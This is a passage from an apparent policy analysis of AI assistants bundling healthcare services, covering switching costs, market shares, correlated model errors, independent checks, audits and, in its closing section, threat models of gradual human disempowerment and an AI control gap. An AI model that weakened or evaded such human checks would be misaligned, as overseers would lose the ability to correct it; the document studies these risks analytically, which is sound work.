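If each established user is worth an extra $120 over two years, competing suppliers have a reason to spend up to that much to attract each new user. They might offer a free year or a free set of consultations. A user who got the whole $120 back would lose nothing overall. But suppliers may return only part of it, especially if few of them compete. People who don't expect the later price rise can also choose badly.

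By the same arithmetic, a new firm that wants to win a million established users from an equally good assistant has to cover their $120 million in switching costs. With good portability, it would need only $30 million. It might recover the money later, once its own users find it hard to leave, but it has to find investors who will wait.

Some of the companies that answered the French authority's consultation think this pattern has begun. Several office software suites include an assistant at no extra charge, and one respondent predicted that the suites' owners would start selling the assistants separately at very high prices once competitors had left the market. Some businesses have also been surprised to find that their bills could double or triple when suppliers replaced flat fees with charges based on use, as Anthropic did for its business subscribers in April 2026.

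The authority said that low introductory prices followed by such increases could be an abuse, but accepted that suppliers have rising costs to cover. Because higher costs would affect rivals too, the gap between a supplier's price and an equally good rival's is better evidence of lock-in than a price rise alone.

### How concentrated the market is

The authority reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together had more than 84% of the world market for AI agents in May 2026. It took the figure from a press article citing Sensor Tower, a market research firm. *AI's free-for-all phase may be coming to an end* (Nolan, 2026) gives the separate shares, which add up to 84.4%. The user numbers below come from *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (Tech Newsday, 2026), and the minutes come from Sensor Tower's own summary, *State of AI 2026* (Huang, 2026).

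| Assistant | Share of users | Monthly users | Minutes per user per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 46.4% | 1.1 billion | 215 |
| Gemini | 27.7% | 662 million | 100 |
| Claude | 10.3% | 245 million | 120 |

Dividing each assistant's users by its share gives about 2.4 billion every time. Sensor Tower therefore seems to have added up the users of all the assistants, which would count someone who uses three of them three times. The 84% is a share of those combined audiences, not of people or revenue.

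Google's own count for Gemini was higher, at more than 900 million monthly users in May. With that number, ChatGPT's share would fall to about 42%, but the three companies would still have roughly 86% combined.

Time spent gives a different result. If the averages in the table hold for all users, ChatGPT accounts for about 71% of the minutes people spend with these three assistants. In mobile apps alone, ChatGPT, Gemini and the Chinese assistant DeepSeek accounted for nearly 90% of the time in the first quarter, according to Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026). Claude is not in the top three on this measure, perhaps because many people use it on the web.

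The market is highly concentrated on any of these measures, but none of them counts the bookings or purchases people make through each assistant. A pharmacy would care much more about that number, because an assistant with a small share of all conversations could still supply half the pharmacy's new customers.

### Easier to start than to grow

A firm can offer an assistant without training a model. It can pay to use another company's model or run an open-weight model, which anyone can download. Even Amazon and Apple, which could afford to rely on their own models, use outside ones in some of their assistants.

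The owner of a rented model can give a competing firm worse service, raise prices, change the model or forbid the firm to train another model on its answers. Governments can also restrict access. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users of two of its strongest models, and lifted the restrictions a few weeks later. A European health assistant that relied on either model would have needed a replacement at once. Firms can reduce this risk by using several models. Open-weight models also make firms less dependent on suppliers, but may not keep up with the best models.

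The authority found that new firms have more trouble growing than entering the market, mainly because they struggle to reach users. Google can put Gemini on Android phones, Microsoft can add Copilot to Word and Excel, and Meta can offer Meta AI inside WhatsApp, which has 3 billion users. People come across these assistants without looking for them, and their questions then help the companies improve the product.

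This advantage appears to be large in China. In September 2025, AI features inside existing apps had 706 million users there and phone makers' assistants had 535 million, compared with 287 million for separate AI apps, according to Caixin Global's *ByteDance in Talks With Smartphone Makers to Embed AI Assistant* (2025). Some people may have used a built-in AI feature only because it was on the screen, so the gap in serious use is probably smaller.

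Running costs are another obstacle. After the large one-time expense of training a model, a firm still pays for every request. According to one estimate in the French opinion, an answer cost about 4 cents in 2023, while a complex errand organised by an agent costs an average of $1.20 in 2026. At that price, a new firm with a million users who each want five errands a month would spend $6 million a month. Anthropic has the highest proportion of paying users in the field, at 13%. If the new firm matched that proportion and charged $20 a month, its monthly revenue would be $2.6 million.

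A firm in that position can limit free use, raise more money or seek income from advertisers and suppliers. A company with a profitable shop or search engine can sustain the loss for longer. Complying with regulations is also harder for small firms to afford, because much of the cost is the same whatever a firm's size.

Rivals can overcome these obstacles. OpenAI and Anthropic both grew large without owning a phone operating system or an office suite. OpenAI arrived first, and Anthropic reached many of its users through other companies' software and cloud services. Being built into a popular product doesn't guarantee success. In 2024 OpenAI arranged for Apple to build ChatGPT into Siri, but the press later reported that OpenAI was disappointed by how few users this brought.

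### Signs that users do move

OpenAI had a clear lead in model quality in early 2023, but Google, Anthropic and others have since come much closer. The best open-weight models now come near the leading private ones and often beat older private ones. The cheapest models cost a few cents per million tokens (the fragments of text that models process), while the strongest cost tens of dollars. A small firm can therefore use a cheap model for appointment reminders and pay for a strong one only when a request is difficult.

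Many people also use several assistants at once, which economists call multi-homing. Free versions make this easy. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Leads as Consumers Build Their Own AI Toolkits* quotes Tom Grant of the app research firm Apptopia, who said that people are "building workflows around specific products for specific use cases".

Market shares have changed substantially in a short time. ChatGPT's share of users fell below half for the first time in March 2026. In the year to May, Claude's share in the United States rose from 4.4% to nearly 14%. Fortune (2026) reported in February, using a separate set of app data, that the share of Grok, the assistant from Elon Musk's xAI, had risen from 1.6% to 15.2% in a year.

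ChatGPT lost market share while gaining users, and its mobile app passed a billion monthly users in May. Much of the shift in share must have come from newcomers who chose a rival and from people who added a second assistant. This helps rivals, but it doesn't show that established users can leave. The University of Maryland's *New Study Finds AI Assistant Market Isn’t Zero-Sum* (2026) describes research that found ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude were all growing. The researchers warned that the companies might not coexist so easily once the market stops expanding.

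Better evidence comes from March 2026, after OpenAI made an agreement with the US Department of War and Anthropic declined one. Removals of the ChatGPT app rose to about three times their usual level in the week of 9 March, and Huang reports that many of those users appeared to switch to Claude. Claude had more daily downloads than ChatGPT from 1 to 5 March, and ChatGPT has led every day since by a much smaller margin than before. Evidently, many people can leave an assistant within days if they are annoyed enough.

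Most people who have switched assistants were probably leaving a product that answered questions. EMARKETER's *ChatGPT’s market share decline marks AI’s shift from models to distribution* compares switching assistants with the streaming video market, where someone who cancels a subscription loses little more than a watchlist. A patient who has connected an assistant to a pharmacy, an insurer and a bank card would lose more by switching. They may still ask three assistants about a sore throat but let only one order the medicine. The French authority expects portability to matter much more if people settle on one main assistant.

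### Cheaper entry for clinics and shops

Rivals may also find it easier to enter the markets that assistants send people to. *Artificial Intelligence and Competitive Dynamics in Downstream Markets* (2025), an OECD background note, examines firms that use AI to produce other products, such as medical care or loans. It argues that AI can reduce the size a firm needs to compete, because a small team can do work that used to require a large one.

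The note cites an experiment with more than 750 consultants in which those with access to GPT-4 completed 12% more tasks and took 25% less time on them. Their work improved in quality by 43% among the weaker performers and 17% among the stronger ones, which suggests that a new firm could manage with fewer experienced staff. In another trial, expert programmers worked about 19% more slowly with AI tools from early 2025. Both studies used systems far weaker than those of late 2026, so their exact numbers are a poor guide to what a new firm could do today.

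In customer service, for example, the note puts the cost of an enquiry at $0.25 to $0.50 when AI handles it and $3 to $6 when a person does, though these figures come from Teneo, which sells AI customer service software. At those rates, a new clinic with 10,000 routine enquiries a year would save at least $25,000 a year by having AI handle them.

Savings like this could help a clinic survive an attempt to shut it out. In the earlier tying example, the clinic network closed because its remaining visits contributed only $3,000 a week towards fixed costs of $4,000. If AI had cut those fixed costs to $2,500, the network would have stayed open.

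But large firms can use the same tools and may have more data to adapt them with. The OECD also notes that small firms can find the initial investment hard to afford. Its argument is more convincing for clinics and pharmacies than for the assistant that patients use to find them. AI could make new clinics much cheaper to open while leaving them dependent on a few companies for patients. The OECD warns in the same note that relying on AI to compare suppliers may raise consumers' switching costs.

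### WeChat, Alipay and the AI phone

China has had super-apps, which cover much of daily life, for over a decade. Tencent launched WeChat as a messaging service in 2011 and added payments in 2013. In 2014 it let people send each other digital versions of the red envelopes of cash that families give at Lunar New Year, which persuaded millions to link a bank card. Since 2017, other firms have been able to offer mini-programs, small apps that open inside WeChat.

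Unlike WeChat, which began as a messaging app, Alipay grew out of online shopping. The online retailer Alibaba started it in 2004 to hold buyers' money until their goods arrived, and it later added savings, transport and mini-programs. Xiong's newsletter article *When AI Wants to Be Your New Portal* says the two apps' mini-programs offer about 200 public services, and it calls the pair a duopoly that held back potential competitors. In many cities people can conveniently book and pay for a hospital appointment in either app.

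The two companies also restricted each other's services. From 2013, WeChat users could not directly open links to Taobao, Alibaba's main shopping site. To show a friend a product, they had to send a code for the friend to copy into another app. Taobao did not accept WeChat's payment service.

In April 2021 China's market regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, about $2.8 billion, for pressing merchants not to sell on rival platforms. That September the industry ministry told internet companies to stop blocking each other's links. WeChat began letting users open these links in private chats within days and in group chats more gradually. Taobao didn't add WeChat's payment service until September 2024.

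By 2021 hundreds of millions of people in China had both apps, but the blocks between the apps remained. Having both let shoppers get around the blocks with some trouble, but merchants still couldn't send customers freely from one app to the other. Similarly, a patient with two assistants may find that neither will pass records to a clinic in the other's bundle.

WeChat is harder to leave than an AI assistant in one important respect, because people need it to keep in touch with friends and relatives who use it. The French authority found no such direct network effect for AI agents. A user can switch assistants without persuading anyone else to switch. Super-apps like WeChat are therefore a better guide to how large platforms treat rivals than to how hard it will be for users to leave an assistant.

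That treatment was visible again on 1 December 2025, when ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, introduced a phone assistant based on its Doubao model. Doubao was already one of China's most popular AI apps, with 172 million monthly users. The phone maker ZTE built the assistant into its Nubia M153 and gave it permission to read the screen and tap buttons in other apps.

Within days, users reported that WeChat had logged them out when they asked the assistant to operate it, with a warning about an abnormal "login environment" (Li, Lv and Zheng, *WeChat, Chinese Banking Apps Block ByteDance's New AI Mobile Agent*, 2025). Banking apps reacted similarly. Alibaba's Taobao and Alipay also restricted the phone, according to Caixin Global's *ByteDance Riles Smartphone Ecosystem With AI Pitch* (2025), while Tencent denied taking any action aimed at it. ByteDance then cut back what the assistant could do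 in finance, games and apps that reward users for activity.

The banks objected because, according to Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, they could not tell the assistant's actions from the customer's, which made fraud harder to detect. The assistant's defenders saw the dispute as a fight over traffic and data. Sang Jitao, a professor at Beijing Jiaotong University, said the phone had "taken a bite out of someone else's cake". As in Amazon's dispute with Perplexity, both explanations may be right.

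The 2021 instruction covered links that people open themselves, not software that taps buttons for them. Some media reported that regulators had summoned ByteDance over security and competition, but TechNode's *ByteDance denies reports of regulatory meeting over Doubao AI phone* (2025) cites a source who said this was untrue. ByteDance had a popular assistant, a willing phone maker and the deep access to the device that the EU has ordered Google to give its rivals. It still couldn't operate the apps that people used most, because the apps' owners refused.

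## Which checks disappear when one operator runs every link

When separate firms handle different parts of a healthcare visit, each can catch some of the others' mistakes. A pharmacist may question a dose, and an insurer may refuse to pay for a test. These checks can fail if the checker profits from the mistake or relies on the same AI model as the person who made it. A single operator can also prevent mistakes, because less information gets lost in handoffs. Common ownership by itself seems to weaken the checks less than a shared profit motive or shared software does.

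### What each check catches

Suppose the clinician prescribes amoxicillin, a type of penicillin, for the sore throat, and the patient is allergic to penicillin. A pharmacist who has the allergy on file can call the clinic before the patient takes the drug. The mistake does harm only if the clinician and the pharmacist both miss the allergy. Other links offer similar protection.

| Check | What it can catch | If one firm owns both sides | If one AI model does both sides |
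|---|---|---|---|
| A clinician reviews the assistant's advice | A missed danger sign, such as trouble breathing | Survives if the clinician questions the patient afresh | Weak if the model also writes the summary the clinician reads |
| A second doctor reviews a referral | A wrong diagnosis or needless surgery | Weaker if the firm earns money from the referral | Weak if both doctors start from the model's suggestion |
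| A pharmacist reviews the prescription | An allergy, a wrong dose, a clash with another drug | Usually survives, because the pharmacist has a separate licence and duties | Weak if the pharmacist just accepts what the software has approved |
| An insurer audits the bill | Needless care, or charges for care nobody gave | Weaker if the insurer belongs to the same group | Weak if the model prepares the claim and reviews it |
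| Another clinic sees the patient if treatment fails | A wrong diagnosis | Lost if all follow-up stays inside the bundle | Weak if the other clinic uses the same model |

Insurers audit bills to save money, but an audit can also expose poor care, such as a clinic that orders a scan for every headache. An insurer in the same group as the clinic has less reason to object, and under the medical loss ratio rule, the group can even gain from a higher bill. Insurers don't audit Amazon's message visits, because those visits bypass them.

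If OpenAI's trials with insurers and makers of clinical software succeed, its models might soon both prepare a request for approval and help the insurer check it.

Pharmacists catch many mistakes even when they work for the same hospital as the prescriber. *Pharmacists’ Interventions on Electronic Prescriptions from Various Specialty Wards* reports that pharmacists at a Malaysian public hospital intervened on 3.2% of electronic prescriptions. *Prescribing errors in electronic prescriptions for outpatients intercepted by pharmacists* reports that pharmacists at a Chinese hospital caught more than 500 errors in outpatients' prescriptions in three months, 76 of them severe. Some interventions only deal with drug shortages, but the severe errors alone would justify the check.

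Pharmacists can catch improper prescriptions that review software misses. *The impact of pharmacist oriented mode on risk control* describes a Chinese centre for intravenous drugs where pharmacists rechecked prescriptions that the software had approved. They judged 1% of these improper under a pharmacist-centred working method, compared with 0.24% in a control group. The value of the check therefore seems to depend on how much time and responsibility their employer gives them.

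### Why a checker needs to make different mistakes

In this example, which uses invented numbers, two in every 100 prescriptions are wrong. An independent checker catches 80% of the errors, while a checker that shares the prescriber's blind spots catches only 20%.

| Who checks | Errors caught | Wrong prescriptions left per 100 | Per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% | 2 | 20,000 |
| A checker with the same blind spots | 20% | 1.6 | 16,000 |
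| An independent checker | 80% | 0.4 | 4,000 |
| Two checkers, independent of the prescriber and each other | 96% | 0.08 | 800 |

Even a careful checker can miss the same errors as the prescriber, because both may rely on a record that leaves out a patient's allergy, or on a model that underestimates how badly two drugs interact.

The weaker checker lets through four times as many wrong prescriptions as the independent one, but their overall accuracy is similar. If both approve all 98 correct prescriptions, the independent checker judges 99.6% of prescriptions correctly and the weaker one 98.4%.

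### Whether AI models make the same mistakes

AI models from different companies often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models had more of their errors in common, even when they came from different companies.

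Newer models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they went wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

A standard formula converts this overlap into a number of independent opinions:

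independent opinions = k / [1 + (k − 1) × r]

Here k is the number of models and r is the average correlation between their errors, from 0 for none to 1 for complete overlap. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured a correlation of 0.391 among nine models from seven families. The formula gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 effective votes. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, and Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as correct, so some answers counted as errors may have been reasonable readings. But a separate test, in which the models chose between two answers, gave a similar 2.0.

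Medical evidence is thinner. Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, gave seven consumer AI systems 32 real cases, mostly involving X-rays or other scans. All seven systems failed 11 of the cases. On 9 of the 11 multiple-choice cases, most of the systems picked the same wrong option. A patient who asked several of these assistants for a second opinion could easily have mistaken their agreement for confirmation.

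These results exaggerate the problem for ordinary visits, because Sharma and colleagues chose cases that they expected AI to fail. Pairs of systems got the same result, pass or fail, 74.4% of the time, not far above the 66.8% expected if their errors were independent. No doctors took the same test, so we can't tell from it whether doctors would have missed the same things.

*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) compared doctors with five older AI models on 2,133 written cases. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong diagnosis more often than a model and a doctor who were both wrong. When a model missed the correct diagnosis, an individual doctor named it 30% to 38% of the time, although most of the models beat the average doctor overall. The models also found 31% to 51% of the diagnoses that individual doctors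 missed. Today's models are much stronger and probably leave less for a doctor to catch, but a less accurate checker can still be useful if it makes different mistakes.

### Can a model check its own work?

The agents that review Health AI's conversations protect patients only if they notice what the first agent missed.

*Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model reviewing its own answers found more errors than a reviewer from another model family, but also rejected 35% of the answers that were already right. It made 6.6 rejections for each useful correction, compared with 2.3 for the other reviewer, and only the other reviewer significantly improved accuracy.

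Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in computer code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two reviews by the model that had written the material found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of these with a review by a different company's model raised the figure to 56.7%. But two reviews by that other model did about as well as one from each, so the improvement may have come from the other model being a better reviewer rather than from its being a different model.

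Models don't always favor their own work. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) found little or no such bias when a machine could verify the correction. A machine can also verify some medical decisions. Ordinary software can compare a prescription with an allergy list or a maximum dose without relying on any AI model's judgment.

Clinical judgement is harder to check. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026) tested 15 models on pairs of medical notes, one with an error and one with the error corrected. The models often found the relevant passage but gave both notes the same verdict. An operator that counted only the errors flagged would overrate a model that flags nearly everything.

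Keeping a clinician in the chain doesn't guarantee an independent check. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, cite a randomised trial in which wrong AI advice reduced physicians' accuracy by 14 to 18 percentage points, despite 20 hours of training about AI. Clinicians can also influence the AI. In a sample of 58 cases from another trial, the AI gave every diagnosis on the clinician's list 48% of the time when it answered second, but 3% of the time when it answered first. Amoei and colleagues therefore recommend that clinicians record their own view before they see the AI's.

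### Doctors who sell the medicine they prescribe

A checker may also notice a needless prescription and have no reason to object, because the business it works for profits from the sale. The best evidence of how much this conflict of interest matters comes from countries that let doctors dispense drugs.

Only some Swiss cantons allow doctors to dispense the drugs they prescribe, while national rules set drug prices and insurance cover. *Financial incentives and physician prescription behavior* (Burkhard, Schmid and Wüthrich, 2018) used these differences between cantons to compare similar doctors. Dispensing raised annual drug costs per patient by 52% for general practitioners and 56% for specialists. Patients received more medicine, at slightly lower average prices. *Rents for Pills* (Müller, Schmid and Gerfin, 2022) studied a reform that gave doctors the right to dispense, and found a smaller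 increase of about $20 per patient.

*Physician drug dispensing in Switzerland* (2016), by Trottmann, Frueh and colleagues, found, however, that total healthcare costs were about the same whether or not patients got their medicine mainly from doctors. The study used insurance claims from 101,784 patients in Zurich. Patients who got their medicine mainly from doctors saw doctors more often but had lower drug costs, because they used more generic drugs. Trottmann and colleagues caution that costs per doctor can mislead, since a patient who sees several doctors adds less to each doctor's costs. Together, the Swiss studies suggest that dispensing changes how doctors treat people, but not that it always raises total costs.

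South Korea's experience is closer to the sore throat, which usually comes from a virus that antibiotics can't treat. Before 2000, Korean doctors could sell drugs at a profit. After a ban on dispensing, the share of patients with viral illnesses who got antibiotics fell from 80.8% to 72.8%, according to *Prohibiting physicians from dispensing drugs reduces overall drug use and inappropriate prescribing*, from AHRQ, a US government research agency. For bacterial illnesses, where antibiotics can help, it fell only from 91.6% to 89.7%. Profit was evidently one reason doctors prescribed needless antibiotics, but most patients with viral illnesses still got them after the ban.

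Taiwan began to separate prescribing from dispensing in 1997, but it let clinics keep dispensing if they hired a pharmacist. Drug spending per visit fell by 12% to 36% at clinics that didn't hire one, relative to cities without the reform. Nearly 60% of clinics hired one and went on prescribing much as before. A pharmacist on the clinic's payroll can still catch a wrong dose, but does little to discourage profitable but unnecessary prescriptions.

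Profit can also affect how many days a prescription covers. English practices that dispense drugs earn a fixed fee of £2.08 to £2.35 each time they do so. In *Dispensing practices issue shorter prescription lengths compared with non-dispensing practices*, Holdroyd, Loftus and colleagues (2026) studied seven drugs and found that these practices wrote prescriptions 18% to 26% shorter than other practices. The more patients a practice could dispense to, the shorter its prescriptions were, which makes the fee a likely cause. A practice that supplies a drug every 28 days instead of every 56 collects about £14 more a year in fees for that patient.

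### What American law says about these conflicts

Two US federal laws address this problem. The Anti-Kickback Statute makes it a crime to knowingly pay for referrals of patients whose care a federal health programme covers. The Stark Law generally bars doctors from referring Medicare patients for certain services, including outpatient prescription drugs, to businesses in which they have a financial interest. Lawmakers worried that such payments would lead to needless care at public expense and steer patients away from better or cheaper suppliers.

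Both laws allow for integrated companies by making exceptions for genuine employees. The Stark rules even let an employer require its doctors to refer patients within the company, provided that the patient's preference, the insurer's choice and the doctor's medical judgement can each override that requirement. Neither law generally applies when the patient pays directly for both the visit and the medicine, although some states have broader rules.

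A salaried clinician in an AI bundle may gain nothing personally from a prescription, which would make the conflict of interest weaker than for a Swiss doctor who profits from the drugs they prescribe. But the company decides which conditions to treat by message, how long clinicians spend on each case and which treatment the software suggests first. Those decisions could raise prescribing even if every clinician acted honestly.

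### The attack on Change Healthcare

Separate suppliers also protect patients because some can keep working when another fails. A 2024 cyberattack on Change Healthcare, a clearinghouse that passes claims and payments between insurers, clinics and pharmacies, showed how much this matters in the United States. Change, which UnitedHealth had bought in 2022, handled one in three American healthcare claims, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *The financial losses for hospitals stemming from Change attack*. The American Hospital Association put its volume at 15 billion transactions a year (AHA, 2024).

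The attackers used stolen login details to enter through a remote-access portal that didn't require a second proof of identity. On 21 February, about nine days later, the ransomware group ALPHV BlackCat encrypted large parts of Change's systems. UnitedHealth disconnected the systems to stop the attack from spreading, which also cut off the clinics, hospitals and pharmacies that relied on them.

In AHA's 9 to 12 March survey of about 1,000 hospitals, 94% reported financial harm from the attack and 74% reported effects on patient care. More than 80% said it had affected their cash flow, and nearly 60% of these put the effect on revenue at $1 million a day or more. Some patients waited longer for treatment because hospitals couldn't get insurers' approval.

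UnitedHealth restored its electronic payment system in mid-March and then began restoring claims processing, but many practices waited longer. Five to six weeks after the attack, 36% of respondents to an informal survey reported suspended payments and 32% couldn't submit claims, according to the American Medical Association's *Physicians struggle to keep practices afloat after Change cyberattack*. These figures probably overstate the national average, because the practices in the worst trouble may have been the most likely to answer.

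Hospitals tried other ways to send claims, often with a lot of manual work. According to the Ohio Society of CPAs (2024), 81% of those that did called these efforts only somewhat successful, and two-thirds of hospitals found it difficult to switch clearinghouses. The government advanced Medicare payments to keep providers open, and UnitedHealth lent them billions of dollars.

An attack on an independent clearinghouse of Change Healthcare's size could have caused much the same disruption. Change's market share and the difficulty of switching did more harm than UnitedHealth's ownership. Ten smaller clearinghouses of equal size might suffer more attacks in total, but each attack would stop only a tenth of the payments and leave nine other firms to turn to.

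One outage in an AI bundle might stop a user's advice, booking, messages and medicine deliveries all at once. Independent assistants don't remove this risk if they all book through Zocdoc or run on the same AI model. A clinic that still answers its phone and can send a prescription to any pharmacy has a useful backup, but it has to pay for that backup even in years when nothing goes wrong.

### Mistakes that a single operator can prevent

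Handovers cause mistakes as well as catch them. One large study of handovers between hospital doctors recorded a baseline of 24 medical errors and 4 preventable injuries or other harms per 100 admissions, according to *Adapting the I-PASS Handoff Program for Emergency Department Inter-Shift Handoffs*. The I-PASS programme gives doctors a fixed routine for the end of a shift. They explain how ill the patient is, summarise the case, list what needs doing and say what might go wrong, and the next doctor repeats the main points back. *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital* reports that medical errors fell by 23% and preventable harms by 30% when trainee doctors began using I-PASS.

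Better handovers don't always improve results for patients. *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* found no significant change in readmissions, infections or several other outcomes after an orthopaedic department adopted the I-PASS handover programme. The study compared about 1,000 patients before the change with a similar number after it, which may be too few to detect a modest improvement.

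All these handovers took place inside hospitals, so having a single owner doesn't automatically prevent errors when staff hand over to each other. A good routine seems to help. Separate firms probably lose more information than two shifts on one ward, because they often keep separate records, but these studies didn't measure that.

An assistant with the full record could tell the clinician about the penicillin allergy before anyone writes a prescription. In the invented example, the separate firms miss 0.4 wrong prescriptions in 100. To match that, an operator whose checker catches only 20% of errors would have to reduce wrong prescriptions from 2 in 100 to 0.5, since 80% of 0.5 is 0.4. That 75% reduction is much larger than the I-PASS programme achieved, though an assistant might manage it for mistakes that come purely from missing information.

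A single operator can't blame another firm for a mistake, but it also holds nearly all the evidence of what happened. When separate firms run the clinic and the pharmacy, the pharmacy's record of a phone call can contradict the clinic's account.

Liability encourages careful checking only if injured patients can prove what happened. Suppose a missed allergy costs a patient $10,000, but only one such patient in ten wins full compensation. The operator expects to pay $1,000 per mistake, so it saves money by dropping a check that costs $2,000 for each mistake it prevents, even though patients lose five times that amount.

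### What an outside inspector would need to see

To judge these checks, a regulator or independent clinician would need records of individual cases, not just the operator's average accuracy. The operator doesn't normally collect some of these records.

| What the inspector needs | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| The clinician's view before seeing the AI's advice | Whether clinician and model miss the same cases |
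| The model's version and the information it received | Whether an update or a missing record caused a mistake |
| Prescriptions that pharmacists questioned, and what happened next | Whether pharmacists can still stop a mistake |
| Prescribing rates, pharmacy income and staff bonuses | Whether profit influences treatment |
| Later visits to clinics outside the bundle | Mistakes the operator never hears about |

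A bundle's operator can see when a patient sends another message, but not when the patient gives up on the service and goes to an emergency department. That record would have to come from insurers or other clinics.

Amoei and colleagues propose a way to measure the mistakes a clinician and a model share. Experts establish the right answer for a set of the clinic's own cases, then compare it with the clinician's unaided answer and the model's. In their invented example of 1,000 cases, the clinician is wrong in 9.5% and the model in 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71% of cases (9.5% × 7.5%). In the example, both are wrong in 1.5%, about twice as many, so the model is a weaker check on the clinician than its accuracy suggests.

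Such an audit needs many cases. Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a model if shared errors exceed 1.2 times the number expected if errors were independent. At the error rates in their example, even a pair of models with independent errors would clearly pass in only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. A large bundle handles enough visits to supply these cases, while small clinics would have to pool theirs. Experts would still have to review every case, which could be expensive.

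An inspector could test the checks more cheaply by putting 100 wrong prescriptions for invented patients through a test copy of the system and counting how many the pharmacists and software stop. That would easily distinguish a checker that catches 80% from one that catches 20%. The inspector would have to choose the errors and keep them secret so that the operator couldn't prepare for them.

The inspector also needs power to act on the results. Amoei and colleagues want buyers to secure access to logs and the right to test a model before they sign a contract. They also want named people to have the power to pause the tool, and a new audit after every major update. A hospital can demand these terms when it buys AI software. Since a patient who opens a shopping app can't, a regulator would probably have to do it for them.

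## From delegated errands to gradual loss of human control

A company can gain a lot of power over its users while regulators still understand what it does and can make it stop. Gradual disempowerment is the much larger claim that people could lose their influence over society step by step. AI bundles show some early parts of that process, as people hand over choices and firms have less reason to pay for human backups. But governments can still correct large technology companies, and nobody has shown that a loss of control would be permanent.

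### Three claims that need different evidence

Warnings about AI bundles often run three claims together.

| Claim | What it would look like in healthcare | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| A company gains power over its users | Patients accept higher prices or worse clinics because leaving is too much trouble | Terms that get worse without users leaving |
| People stop understanding or directing the systems | Neither the company's staff nor a regulator can explain why patients go to one clinic, or reliably change it | Failed attempts to predict, explain or correct the system's decisions |
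| Society loses the means to correct its course | Lawmakers order a change, but no institution can carry it out without stopping care | Corrections that fail in many places, with no realistic way to rebuild human control |

Each can happen without the others. A company might know how its assistant ranks clinics and use that knowledge against patients. Engineers at a small company might not understand why an update changed the ranking, even though every patient could stop using the assistant at any time.

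The last claim is the hardest to establish. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines permanent disempowerment as the loss of both meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term direction and any realistic way to regain it, though people could still be alive and prosperous. Before that point, authority passes to AI systems, human influence declines, and the means of restoring it disappear. Evidence for one of these steps doesn't establish the next. Delegation alone isn't disempowerment, because people may still have the right to decide, a replacement for the system, and institutions that can change the arrangement. For example, someone who lets an assistant order throat lozenges still has all three.

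Sienicki and Sienicki also express the problem of control as a gap:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

C_AI is what AI systems can do at time t, and C_control is the ability of people and institutions to understand, limit and interrupt those systems. Neither has an agreed unit, so the formula is shorthand and can't produce an actual value. A growing gap between them may be harmless if the safeguards were more than sufficient to begin with, while a constant gap may already be too wide.

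### One assistant for everything

Most of the evidence on steering and exclusion concerns purchases. A company's power would reach further if the same assistant also handled news, messages and dealings with the government. Colville calls such an assistant a "universal digital intermediary" and links the idea to *Dilemmas of Delegation*, a report from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British AI and society research body. In an earlier post, the institute wrote that major companies were using their existing market power to place AI assistants between people and the online services they already used.

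These companies already have many products to build on. Colville lists 29 from Google and 18 from Microsoft, from phones and browsers to email and maps, and many of them share data with the company's assistant or lead people to it. An assistant with that much information could charge each person a different price. If its data showed that a patient had a fever, a job interview the next day and plenty of money in the bank, it might quote $70 for a visit that others get for $49.

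The Open Markets Institute's *Same Gatekeepers, New Gateway*, published in November 2026, warns that AI agents could concentrate political as well as market power in a few companies. Colville, who summarises its argument, notes that people already ask assistants about politics and act on the answers. Whoever controls an assistant can influence which stories its users see and how it presents them. *Same Gatekeepers, New Gateway* also warns that a company that controls access to essential services could threaten to withdraw it for political ends.

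Today that threat would be fairly weak. If Amazon closed a patient's account, another pharmacy could still fill the prescription. The threat would be much stronger if one login gave access to the patient's medicine, bank and welfare benefits, and the offices that once handled these in person had closed. Governments could also use such a company. The brief US order in June that cut off foreign users of two Anthropic models shows that a state can decide who may use an AI service.

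Colville's warning is a prediction based on companies' incentives, and it depends on one or a few firms dominating the market and on who controls the assistant. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025) contrasts agents that platforms run with "agent advocates", which users control. An agent advocate could do just as many errands while reducing the platforms' power, so people could have the convenience without depending on one company.

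### Why institutions have needed people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) begins with institutions rather than companies, and calls an institution aligned if it broadly produces what people want. People in rich countries can reliably buy coffee, for example, although few of the farmers, drivers and baristas who supply it know or care about the customer. They work mostly for money, and the customer can pay them because the customer also does useful work.

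People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike, boycott a company or choose one shop over another. They also have influence because institutions can't run without them. Workers receive about 60% of US national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, so companies need people as both staff and customers. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and even a dictator needs guards, who might refuse an order.

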